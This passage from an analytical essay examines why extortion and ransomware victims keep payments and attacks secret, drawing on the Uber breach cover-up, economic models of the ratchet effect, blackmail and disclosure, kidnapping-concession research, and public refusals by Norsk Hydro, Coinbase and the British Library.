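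Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had just shown that some of it was not. He and his team knew that news of the breach would look very bad after what Uber had told the FTC.

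The secret lasted about a year. In the autumn of 2017 Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive, and Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded no data. He also left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of its settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting obligations.

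Federal prosecutors charged one of the hackers, who pleaded guilty in 2019, and then charged Sullivan. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) calls Sullivan's case the first criminal case against a company official for his handling of a hack. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

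On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in March 2025 and again in an amended opinion that November. McKeown reasoned that access is either authorised or unauthorised when it happens. She added that Sullivan's rule could encourage extortion, because hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on retroactive permission as part of the deal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear the case, so the conviction stands.

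While the breach stayed secret, Uber stayed on course for a milder settlement. Sullivan also benefited, because news of the breach would have cast doubt on his testimony. But he took a much larger personal risk than the company's owners, who stood to benefit from the settlement without having made the decision. When the breach became public, Uber was given extra reporting obligations, and Sullivan lost his job and got a criminal record. The drivers gained nothing from the silence and went a year without knowing that someone had taken their licence numbers.

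In another company, a manager might instead hide a payment that the owners would have wanted to disclose. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that speaking would have harmed the company, since speaking might have harmed only whoever made the decision.

Sullivan's conviction gives managers a reason to be more open, but mostly with the authorities. The obstruction charge depended on an FTC investigation that was already under way. A misprision charge doesn't require an investigation, but a manager can avoid it by reporting the hack to the police, without telling customers or competitors.

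### Who benefits when a victim speaks

Most of the risks above fall on the victim and its managers, while much of the benefit of speaking goes to others, which economists call a positive externality. A victim that explains how intruders got in helps other companies close the same gap, and one that names the coercer helps the police connect cases. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told Computer Weekly that the few organisations that had published accounts of their attacks must have prevented many other attacks. His reasoning is plausible, though he gave no figures and prevented attacks are hard to count.

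Suppose, using invented figures, that speaking would cost a victimised firm £50,000 in legal fees and lost trade and bring it £5,000 worth of help, while each of 1,000 similar firms would avoid £200 of expected losses by learning from its account. The total benefit would be £205,000, but the victim would be £45,000 worse off. The other firms could cover its loss for £45 each, but each would rather leave the others to pay.

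This is a problem for the argument that a bad reputation restrains coercers. In the earlier formula, a larger number of counterparts, *n*, increases both the value of a warning and the business that the coercer could lose. But it does not increase *s*, the probability that the victim speaks, because the victim gains nothing from warning them. A large number of counterparts may therefore offer less protection than the formula suggests.

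Some victims do speak for the sake of others. Several told Ipsos that they felt a duty to report, and one at a very small business said the authorities could do nothing about attacks if nobody ever mentioned them. Ipsos recruited partly through reporting services, so people who feel this duty are probably over-represented. A confidential report lets them fulfil it without alarming customers, but other potential victims then benefit only if the authority passes on what it learns. Hüsch recommends that the lawyers, insurers and technical specialists who work with many victims also pass information between those victims, with the victims' consent.

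### Help in return for a report

Reporting can also benefit the victim. The FBI gave Hive's victims decryption keys, and many of the Sophos respondents said that the authorities had helped them recover their data. The authorities can sometimes recover money as well. The US fuel pipeline company Colonial Pipeline reportedly paid its attackers $4.4 million in May 2021, and the Department of Justice seized about $2.3 million of it the following month. If victims could rely on help like this, self-interest alone would often be reason enough to report.

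In the British interviews, many victims who had reported to Action Fraud were disappointed. Some waited days or weeks for a reply, and by then they had often found other help or recovered their files. Some got little more than advice not to engage with the attackers, and one medium-sized business described reporting as a distraction from dealing with the attack. Victims who only wanted a crime number for their insurer or to pass on information were more satisfied. Hüsch also found that victims expected little technical help from the police and felt especially unsupported when nobody returned their calls.

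Victims thought better of some other agencies. The few who dealt with the National Cyber Security Centre or the National Crime Agency mostly spoke well of them, and one very small business was grateful to the Information Commissioner's Office for searching the dark web and finding none of its customers' data. Report Fraud has since replaced Action Fraud and may be more helpful, but the interviews took place too early to show whether it is.

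Even the Hive operation gave victims limited reason to report, because Hive's victims could receive a decryption key without reporting, and prompt reporting did not guarantee a key for victims of other gangs. A key also doesn't help a company if the attackers copied its data without encrypting it.

Victims of any kind of extortion value getting their money back, but they can do that by telling the police in private. If police help were more reliable, more victims would probably report in confidence, which would lead to more arrests. Others who deal with the coercer would still know nothing unless the police told them.

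## Does being known to have paid attract more demands?

A victim that pays may keep quiet more out of worry about the next coercer than about its customers or the courts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the strongest effect of a concession on the victim's own prospects is that it encourages others to threaten the same victim. Conceding to a demand for $10,000 can therefore cost far more than that. Ordinary bargaining lacks this drawback, because someone who makes a good deal mostly attracts offers of more deals.

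### What a payment reveals

Economists call the mechanism behind this fear the ratchet effect. A payment reveals that the payer can and will pay, so the next demand is higher or more likely. In *The Dynamics of Corruption with the Ratchet Effect*, Choi and Thum (2000) model a corrupt official who sells the licences that entrepreneurs need to open a shop. The official knows how earnings vary across the group but not what any one entrepreneur earns. In the first year, the official names a price, and each entrepreneur either pays or stays out of business. In the second year, the official demands another payment from those who paid and can offer newcomers a different price. The official cannot make a binding promise in advance about the second year.

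Suppose 1,000 entrepreneurs have yearly earnings spread evenly between zero and £100,000, and everyone values the two years equally. An official who could make a binding promise would charge £50,000 each year. The 500 entrepreneurs who earn more than that would pay, and the official would collect £50 million over the two years.

Without the promise, anyone who pays in the first year reveals that they earn a lot, and the official will charge them more in the second. Entrepreneurs foresee this, so the official has to start with a lower price. In Choi and Thum's solution, the first-year price is £30,000, and only the 400 entrepreneurs who earn more than £60,000 pay it. The official then doubles their price to £60,000 and sells licences to 300 newcomers at £30,000. Someone who earns £55,000 could afford the first-year price but waits. If they paid it, they would face a demand for £60,000 a year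 later and have to close. They would be no better off than if they had opened a year late at the newcomers' price.

The official now collects only £45 million, so being able to demand more from known payers has cost the official £5 million. Choi and Thum suggest that a corrupt official may therefore choose not to keep track of who has paid, for instance by issuing import licences that the holders can resell.

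Demands can rise without the ratchet effect. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum, 1998) presents an earlier model in which businesses that have already paid can pass themselves off as newcomers, which removes the ratchet effect. The official still raises the price in the second year, because by then the entrepreneurs have put money into their businesses that they would lose by leaving. In the simplest version of the model, the second demand exceeds the first by the amount each entrepreneur has invested.

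Choi and Thum illustrate both models with the American company Gulf Oil, which had invested $200 million in South Korea by 1966. The ruling party asked Gulf for a $1 million campaign contribution that year, and for $10 million four years later. The party may have learned from the first request how much Gulf could pay, or it may have known that Gulf could not move its investment out of the country.

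### Who gains from a secret payment

The ratchet effect gives a victim a reason to hide its payments from other coercers. But the coercer it is paying can recognize this and charge for keeping the payments secret.

In an invented example, a victim faces two coercers, one after the other. Each can cause the victim a loss of 10, and the victim discounts second-round losses to 0.9 of their size because they come later. The first coercer knows how much is at stake. The second relies on what it has heard about the victim, demanding 10 if it knows the victim has paid more than 4, and 4 otherwise.

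If the victim refuses the first demand, it loses 10 and then pays 4 in the second round, for a total loss of 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6. If it publicly pays a first demand of more than 4, the second coercer asks for 10, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to its loss. The victim will therefore pay at most 13.6 − 9 = 4.6 in public. If the payment stays secret, the second coercer asks for 4, which adds 3.6, so the victim will pay the first coercer up to 10.

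| | Payment is public | Payment is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first demand the victim accepts | 4.6 | 10 |
| Second demand after that payment | 10 | 4 |
| Victim's total loss at that limit | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Victim's total loss if the first demand is fixed at 5 | 13.6 (it refuses) | 8.6 (it pays) |

Secrecy more than doubles what the victim is willing to pay. If the first coercer demands the most the victim will pay, the victim loses 13.6 with or without secrecy, and the first coercer takes the whole gain of 5.4. That gain comes at the second coercer's expense, since it collects 4 instead of 10, and 0.9 × 6 is 5.4. The victim benefits from secrecy only if something keeps the first coercer's demand below that maximum. For example, if a gang asks every victim for 5, secrecy leaves this victim 5 better off.

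The example's result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the first coercer always carries out its threat when refused, and never comes back. The victim can keep its payment secret. The second coercer draws no conclusions from silence and doesn't offer easier terms to a victim it knows refused the first. Real coercers also seldom know exactly how much a victim stands to lose, so a real victim probably keeps some of the gain from secrecy.

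Choi and Thum's model of the ratchet effect gives payers an even less favourable result if a new official is certain to take over in the second year. With the same 1,000 entrepreneurs, the first official can charge £50,000 if the successor will not know who paid, but only £25,000 if the list of payers is public. A successor who has the list will offer newcomers a discount, so the first official must charge less to stop people waiting for it. The successor charges earlier payers £50,000 in both cases. Someone who buys a licence in both years therefore pays £100,000 if the list is secret and £75,000 if it is public.

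Lawsuits provide a parallel, because people who settle them often agree to keep the terms secret. In 1988 Xerox paid two families about $4.75 million and relocated them after they sued over illnesses they blamed on pollution from one of its plants. Xerox admitted no liability, and the judge sealed the records and forbade both sides to discuss the matter with the press or public. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) uses this case to introduce a model of how secrecy affects the price of a settlement.

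In the model, a plaintiff whom a company may have harmed offers it an open settlement or a confidential one at a different price, and the company can accept either or go to trial. The company knows whether another injured person might sue, but the plaintiff can only guess. A trial always alerts that other person, an open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential settlement is the least likely to.

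Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial would cost the company £1 million and would be certain to lead to a later lawsuit costing another £2 million. The chance of that lawsuit is 60% after an open settlement and 10% after a confidential one. To avoid the trial, the company would pay up to £1.8 million for an open settlement or £2.8 million for a confidential one, so it would pay at most £1 million extra for secrecy.

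Daughety and Reinganum find that plaintiffs who sue early always prefer having the option of a confidential settlement. In many cases they take all the extra money that secrecy brings, and the company is no better off than under a ban on such settlements. In some cases the company keeps a share, and in others it does worse than under a ban, because offering one price for a confidential settlement and another for an open one helps the plaintiff tell which companies fear further lawsuits and charge some of them more than the secrecy is worth. Much of the extra money comes in effect from the other injured person, who may never learn that they have a claim.

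These results depend on the plaintiff making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Daughety and Reinganum call them suggestive rather than definitive. In the 1999 model, other injured people learn only that the company may be responsible. Daughety and Reinganum's 2002 follow-up, *Informational Externalities in Settlement Bargaining*, also lets them learn from the outcome of the first case how much the company was to blame. That is closer to the ratchet effect, since the next claimant can now infer something about the company's weakness from how it handled the first claim.

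Even when a company settles a just claim over its own wrongdoing, it has the same motive for secrecy as an extortion victim who fears further demands.

### When the same coercer comes back

Hiding a payment from others does not stop the same extortionist from demanding more, because the extortionist already knows the victim paid. The victim also has no protection like that of a company, which can sue a plaintiff who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

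Leppämäki (1997), in *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, builds a model of blackmail around this problem. In each period the victim pays, and the blackmailer then decides whether to reveal the victim's secret. If the blackmailer keeps quiet, the same thing happens in the next period. The blackmailer's promises are not binding. Leppämäki compares the victim to someone who buys a compromising videotape and cannot know whether the seller has kept a copy.

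In this model, the victim pays nothing if nobody else would pay for the secret. Revealing it would earn the blackmailer nothing and destroy the only thing the blackmailer has to sell, so the threat isn't credible. But if a newspaper offers a reward, the blackmailer can take the victim's money and then sell the story as well. The victim therefore has to make waiting for future payments at least as attractive to the blackmailer as selling now.

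Suppose the newspaper's reward is worth £9,000 after costs, and the blackmailer values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. Payments of £1,000 a year forever, starting next year, are worth £9,000 today. So the victim can buy silence by paying £1,000 every year, including this one. All the payments together are worth £10,000 to the blackmailer, £1,000 more than the reward. Leppämäki calls this extra £1,000 a blackmail premium, which compensates the blackmailer for not selling the story after taking the payment. A single large payment would not work, because the blackmailer would still profit from selling the story afterwards. Leppämäki sees the same pattern in the small, regular sums that criminals collect from shopkeepers as protection money.

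In this model, the blackmailer's repeat demands are not prompted by anything an earlier payment revealed. The price depends on the newspaper's offer, not on how much the victim values the secret, provided that keeping it is worth more to the victim than the payments. Leppämäki was still revising the work nearly three decades later, and the abstract of *Money Or Reputation* (2025) still reports an equilibrium in which the victim pays, but no longer describes it as the only one.

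Like a blackmailer's videotape, stolen company data can be kept after the victim pays, and LockBit kept data that victims had paid it to delete. A blackmail victim can end the threat by revealing the secret. Admitting only to the payment is harder, since people will ask what it was for.

### Repeat ransomware attacks

Surveys can measure how many ransomware victims that paid were attacked again. A high figure would not by itself show that paying attracts more demands, because weak security could produce the same figure by making a company both easier to attack and more likely to pay.

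To see how large this effect can be, suppose 200 companies have each suffered one attack. Of the 100 with weak security and poor backups, 60 pay because they cannot recover their data any other way. Only 10 of the 100 well-defended companies pay. Over the next year, attackers hit half of the weak companies again and a tenth of the strong ones, whether or not they had paid.

Of the 70 companies that paid, 31 (44%) suffer a second attack, compared with 29 of the 130 that refused (22%). Payers appear twice as likely to be attacked again, even though paying had no effect on that risk.

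A fairer test would compare payers with refusers that had similar defences, and establish how the second attacker chose its target. The same gang may have returned through a gap the company never closed. In that case, keeping the payment secret would not have helped, and the company should have closed the gap instead. Secrecy protects the company only if a different attacker would have chosen it because of the payment. Attackers are unlikely to explain their choice in a survey, but leaked chats between gang members might show whether they look for companies that have paid before.

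### Kidnappings and government concessions

Researchers have studied kidnapping for much longer, and governments are useful to study because kidnappers repeatedly threaten their citizens. An early case seems to support the fear that a known payment attracts more demands. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, pirates from Algiers captured American ships in the early 1790s, and Congress sent $1 million to free the ships and crews. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, and over the next 20 years pirates captured another 700 Americans. The payment to Algiers was widely known, and Tripoli acted on it. But pirates had been seizing American ships before Congress paid anyone, and some of the later captures would surely have happened without the payment.

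The most direct statistical evidence is in Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions, and analysed the number of kidnappings in each group with a model that detects when the usual rate changed. For 2001 to 2013, they estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range is 26% to 57%, so the effect was probably weaker in the earlier years. Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because a terrorist group that is growing stronger may win more negotiations and also carry out more kidnappings, without the first causing the second.

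Researchers at RAND have long doubted that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes a RAND study from the 1970s that found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later political kidnappings. Kidnappers gained publicity and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands. A later RAND study by Brian Jenkins, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans*, reviewed 45 years of kidnappings and found that most of the research, old and new, casts doubt on the deterrent effect. One study, however, concluded that American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

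The belief that refusing concessions deters hostage-taking may come partly from a misreading of history. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* points out that kidnappings in Latin America declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. Embassy takeovers declined as embassies became better fortified. Governments were also becoming less willing to give in to hostage-takers, so it was easy to credit their firmness with the whole decline.

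Comparisons between countries do not show much benefit from refusing to pay. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom*, a report by the Washington research institute New America, counted Western hostages taken since 2001. It found 225 from the United States and 137 from Britain, whose governments refuse to pay, against 148 from Italy and 143 from France. The report concludes that there is no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken, and that instability in countries such as Iraq and Syria matters much more. The totals do not account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places, so they cannot rule out a moderate deterrent effect.

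The harm to hostages from refusing to pay is easier to see. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Some of the gap may reflect the groups' particular hostility to the United States and Britain.

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if kidnappers cannot choose their victims very precisely. A group that has received a large ransom from a European government may try to kidnap more foreigners and seize whichever ones it can find. Ransoms would then increase kidnapping in general, as Brandt and colleagues found, without making the payer's own citizens much more likely to be victims. The payer would also have less reason to hide its payment to protect them, since much of the harm would fall on citizens of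 other countries.

Secrecy may do little to protect governments from repeat demands. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom*, European governments all deny paying, although there is plenty of evidence that they do. Their denials may convince voters, but the kidnappers who received the money know they paid. The Council also says kidnappers appear less interested in Americans than in Europeans, though it admits the evidence is largely anecdotal. The figures above do not separate ransoms that became public from those that stayed secret, so they do not show how much secrecy would reduce later kidnappings.

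### Kidnap insurance

Companies that send staff to dangerous places can buy insurance that reimburses a ransom. Insurers commonly require the company to keep the policy secret, often even from the employees it covers. A kidnapper who learns of the policy knows that someone can pay, much as the second coercer in the example knows that a victim can pay if it has publicly paid more than 4. The insurer has an even stronger interest in secrecy than the company, because the company may never face a second kidnapping, while an insurer with many clients will probably have to pay for the next one.

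Clendenin argues in a law journal article that this kind of insurance makes the American policy of no concessions ineffective, because companies keep paying with their insurers' support. Clendenin quotes a journalist who describes an "unintentional conspiracy" in which the kidnappers get cash, the victims have insurance and the insurers get their premiums. The insurers' insistence on secrecy shows that businesses with money at stake take the ratchet effect seriously. That insistence is weaker evidence that secrecy works, since a kidnapper can often guess that a large foreign company is insured.

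### Conceding openly but rarely

A victim could also make its concessions public without attracting more demands if it conceded so rarely that coercers lost, on average, by threatening it. Suppose a coercer gains 10 from a successful threat and loses 2 by carrying out a threat after a refusal. If the victim concedes with probability *p*, the coercer's average gain is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is less than one in six. If the victim uses a random draw to concede one time in ten, the coercer loses an average of 0.8 per threat. Another coercer that hears of a concession and knows this policy still has no reason to threaten the victim.

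Refusing every time would deter coercers even more strongly. But some coercers will make threats anyway, and an occasional concession spares the victim some of the harm. Occasional concessions also help when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair, like the two systems in Kokotajlo's example that each take the other for a bully. If each sometimes accepts the other's terms, they avoid some fights, while neither gains by making excessive demands.

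The one-in-six limit assumes that the coercer always carries out its threat when refused. A coercer that can drop the threat without losing anything gains from any chance of payment, unless the threat was expensive to make. Some threats also cost very little to carry out, which lowers the limit. If publishing a company's stolen files costs a gang 0.1 instead of 2, threatening the company becomes profitable once it concedes more than about one time in a hundred.

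Other coercers must also believe the policy. Suppose a coercer thinks a company is equally likely to be one that always pays or one that pays one time in six. If it then learns of a single payment, it should put the chance of the first type at six in seven, because a company that always pays is six times as likely to have paid. The company would have to establish its policy beforehand, through a long record or a random draw that outsiders can check. It would also have to keep to the policy when paying would save it far more than the coercer is asking.

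Secret payments would undermine such a policy. A company that concedes publicly in 10% of cases and secretly in another 10% has a true rate of 20%, which makes threatening it profitable again. Coercers who suspect hidden payments will therefore discount the company's public record. A government or an insurer faces enough threats to build a convincing record, if it is willing to publish its concessions as well as its refusals. A company that expects to face only one serious threat in its lifetime cannot do this, and if it pays, it still has reason to hide the payment from other coercers.

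## If those who refuse say so, what does silence reveal?

A company can hide a payment by staying silent only if nobody infers the payment from its silence. If companies that refused to pay usually said so, a company that stayed silent after an attack would look as though it had paid. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their customers, and their results show when a silent payer can expect to go unnoticed.

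### How silence becomes bad news

Unravelling is the process in which people with good news disclose it until others treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can label a box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

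Suppose buyers at first assume that a blank box holds an average number of apples, about 50. Sellers with more than 50 apples then gain by labelling their boxes. Once they do, blank boxes hold about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. This continues until only empty boxes are blank. Grossman reaches the same conclusion in one step. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three", so a buyer should assume that a blank box is empty. By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, so even a monopolist who will never see the customer again does best to disclose the full number.

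Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of his evidence about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld evidence is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best to reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

If extortion worked like this, companies that refused and recovered quickly would announce it first. Those that refused and suffered heavy losses would follow, so that nobody mistook them for payers. Companies that had paid a small ransom would then admit it, so that nobody assumed they had paid a large one. Only the victim that had paid the most would have nothing to gain by speaking. But by the rough calculation given earlier, only a little over one in ten ransomware victims that pay disclose even that they were attacked.

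### When nobody knows there is anything to tell

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that his result assumes buyers can detect when a salesman is withholding information. He suggests a model in which they cannot, but does not develop it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, so they cannot assume the worst.

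Suppose attackers hit 20 out of 100 listed companies, and the damage ranges evenly from nothing to 10% of a company's share value. Investors know these figures but not which companies were hit. In Dye's model, only the two companies with the least damage, about 1% or less, disclose their attacks. The other 18 hide theirs, with average damage of 5.5%. Investors therefore mark down each of the 98 silent companies by about 1%, since 18 × 5.5 ÷ 98 is roughly 1. A company with damage of 4% would lose 4% by disclosing and only 1% by keeping quiet. Most of the total loss from these markdowns falls on the 80 companies that were not attacked, because they cannot prove that nothing happened.

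If attackers had hit 80 of the 100 companies, investors would mark silent companies down by 5%, and half of the victims would disclose. If they had hit all 100, investors would know that every silent company was a victim, and the silence would unravel completely, as it does with the apples.

### Silent payers among 100 companies

The same reasoning applies to ransom payments. Suppose again that attackers hit 20 of 100 companies. Eight pay and tell nobody, and 12 refuse. To judge whether a silent company has paid, an outsider needs to know how many of the 12 have said they refused and whether the attack is public knowledge.

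| Refusers who say they refused | Chance that a silent company paid, if attacks are hidden | Chance that a silent company paid, if everyone knows it was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in 100 (8%) | 8 in 20 (40%) |
| Six | 8 in 94 (9%) | 8 in 14 (57%) |
| All 12 | 8 in 88 (9%) | 8 in 8 (100%) |

When attacks are hidden, payers have little to fear from refusers who speak, because observers still can't tell the payers from the 80 companies that nobody attacked. When everyone knows which companies were attacked, each refuser who speaks makes the remaining silent victims look more likely to have paid.

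Outsiders may learn of an attack because the company's website goes down, its shelves are empty or its customers' data turns up online. If a gang lists a company on its leak site during negotiations and then removes the name without publishing any data, outsiders have reason to suspect that the company paid, especially if it says nothing. They cannot be sure, because the gang may have removed a false listing or lost its site to the police.

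After a highly visible attack, Marks & Spencer would not tell MPs whether it had paid a ransom. Suppose a quarter of victims pay, which is about the usual rate, and payers never say so. If no refusers say they refused, a silent victim has a 25% chance of having paid. If half of them do, the chance rises to 40%. But the reasons the company gave for its silence would apply whether it had paid or refused, so its silence is weaker evidence of payment than these figures suggest. A company can protect itself further by declining to comment after every attack, including those where it refuses to pay, but it then gets no public credit for refusing.

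Payers who stay silent may escape suspicion even when everyone knows they have something to tell. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information had, on average, predicted this correctly. A company's customers seldom get such feedback, because most hidden payments never come to light.

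### Hidden attacks and share prices

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) is the most detailed test of these ideas on real companies. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. About three-quarters of the attacks exposed confidential data such as card details or medical records. The study does not cover ransom payments, so its findings apply to them only by analogy.

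Attacks that companies hide are hard to study because those that stay secret can't be counted. Amir and colleagues therefore used attacks that outsiders eventually discovered, for instance when customers noticed fraud or hackers posted stolen passwords. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. They could check this because companies often give the date they learned of an attack. Companies had withheld 47 attacks and disclosed 143. In the remaining 86 cases, outsiders discovered the attack and the company either called it immaterial or, in 30 of them, did not respond.

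The researchers then measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market when investors learned of the attack.

| | Attacks | Average change by three trading days after the news | Average change by 30 trading days after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones, as Dye's model predicts. The companies' own damage estimates are consistent with this conclusion, averaging 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones. But only 32 estimates were available for the two groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

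The separate "immaterial" group weakens this conclusion. A company that hid a minor attack and played it down once outsiders found it would fall into that group, leaving mostly serious attacks among the withheld ones. When the withheld and immaterial groups are combined, the average fall across all 133 attacks is 0.64% over 30 trading days, slightly less than for disclosed attacks. Keeping the groups apart is reasonable because American rules required companies to disclose only material attacks, and some companies may have learned of minor attacks from the outsiders who found them. But outsiders are also more likely to discover serious attacks than minor ones, which would make withheld attacks look worse than they are. The study shows that companies hide some serious attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they hide serious attacks more often than minor ones.

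Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses an attack. In Dye's model, the worst attack that a manager will disclose costs the company as much as silence would. The cost of silence is the average damage from hidden attacks multiplied by the probability, as investors judge it, that a silent company is hiding one. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the worst one, the worst is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56%, the average fall for withheld attacks, gives about 40%, so managers would disclose an attack only when investors already thought there was at least that much chance that the company was hiding one.

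The 40% figure is rough. Share prices over the shorter period give 45%, and the companies' own damage estimates give 69%. Without the assumption that damage is evenly spread, the data support only a minimum of 20%. Shares may also have fallen partly because investors stopped trusting managers who had kept a secret, in which case 40% is too low. The researchers tried to measure this loss of trust separately, but they found a penalty for withholding with one method and not with another.

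Even so, 40% is a high threshold when attacks are hard to see. In the example of 100 companies, investors would put the chance that any silent company was hiding an attack at no more than 20%. Managers of an attacked company would think it worth disclosing the attack only if investors had some other reason to suspect one.

Consistent with this, companies that disclosed their attacks had more outside scrutiny, with an average of 14 stock analysts following them, compared with 10 for companies that withheld theirs. They also had fewer known weaknesses in their financial controls. Managers' own wealth may matter too. Companies whose top executives held above-average amounts of stock and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. That gap could easily be due to chance in a sample of 133, but the attacks these companies withheld also tended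 to be more severe than the ones they disclosed.

### Companies that refused in public

Some victims have refused publicly. In March 2019 ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and forced some of its plants to switch to manual operation. The same day, its finance chief told reporters that the company intended to restore its systems from backups and had no plans to pay. Hydro held further briefings during the recovery, and security specialists praised its openness. It estimated that the attack cost it between 550 and 650 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $70 million) in the first half of the year.

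Hydro could hardly have hidden an attack that disrupted factories in several countries. Silence would have left people guessing whether it had paid, so it had little to lose by saying it had not.

The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase faced a less visible attack. Criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy customers' personal data, and in May 2025 they demanded $20 million not to publish it. Coinbase announced within days that it would not pay and would instead offer a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It also promised to repay customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money. In a filing for investors, it estimated that the incident would cost $180 million to $400 million.

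Coinbase's shares fell by about 7% on the day of the announcement. Investors also learned that day of an official inquiry into the company's past user figures, so it's unclear how much of the fall the attack caused. Customers soon sued over the loss of their data. The refusal may have spared Coinbase further demands, but nobody can observe the demands it would have received if it had paid.

Coinbase had limited opportunity to keep quiet. The criminals could have published the data at any time, some of them were already using it to deceive customers, and a listed company has legal duties to tell investors about serious attacks. Coinbase was largely choosing whether to announce the news itself, along with its refusal to pay and a reward, or let others break it.

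The British Library also made its refusal public, although its recovery was slow and painful. A ransomware gang attacked it in October 2023 and later published hundreds of gigabytes of its data. In March 2024 the library released a detailed review of the attack, in which it said it had neither paid the criminals nor dealt with them, and described how its old systems had made the damage worse. As a public body following a national policy against paying, it had less reason than most companies to treat its decision as a commercial secret.

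All three attacks were visible from the start or likely to become so. They fit the prediction that a refusal is most worth announcing when people would otherwise suspect a payment, though three well-known cases cannot show how refusers usually behave.

### Why more refusers do not speak

Most ransomware victims refuse to pay, but if the attack is hidden, a victim has almost nothing to gain from announcing its refusal. It would remove a suspicion of at most 9% that it had paid, but it would have to admit to a security failure and face the lawsuits and lost customers described earlier.

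When the attack is already public, a refuser's decision to speak depends partly on what other refusers do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would lose £200,000 in trade and further demands if everyone were certain it had paid, and proportionately less if they only suspected it. Announcing a refusal costs £90,000 in legal advice and unwelcome attention. In the example with 20 known victims, eight of whom paid, if no refusers speak, each faces a 40% suspicion, which costs it £80,000. Speaking would cost more, so they all stay silent. But if three refusers speak anyway, perhaps out of a sense of duty, the suspicion facing the others rises to 8 in 17, or 47%, which costs £94,000. The other nine refusers then do better to speak as well, which leaves only the eight payers silent and so identifies them.

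The same industry could therefore settle into general silence or general openness, depending on what only a few companies do. If the attacks were hidden, openness would not spread however many companies spoke, because suspicion would never cost a silent company more than about £18,000.

If a company announces that it refused to pay this year and says nothing about a visible attack next year, people will assume that it paid the second time. A company that isn't sure it will always be able to refuse may therefore prefer never to comment. A refusal is also hard to verify. Doubters can ask whether an insurer or a hired negotiator paid instead, so an announcement may earn the company less credit than it deserves.

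The refusals that companies announce probably turned out better than the ones they keep quiet about. A manager who refused and had everything running again in two days has good news to report, but one who refused and lost a month's sales has to explain to shareholders why paying would not have been cheaper, and may say as little as possible. Even a company that is open about its refusal can choose what to emphasise in a press release, much as the salesman in a variant of Milgrom's model presents the most favourable evidence when the buyer can absorb only a few pieces.

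Gangs have the opposite incentive and use their leak sites to advertise refusals that went badly. Someone deciding whether to pay may therefore hear from victims about quick recoveries and from gangs about ruinous leaks, but not hear about the many refusals that ended in between.

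## Does a victim's silence protect the coercer's reputation?

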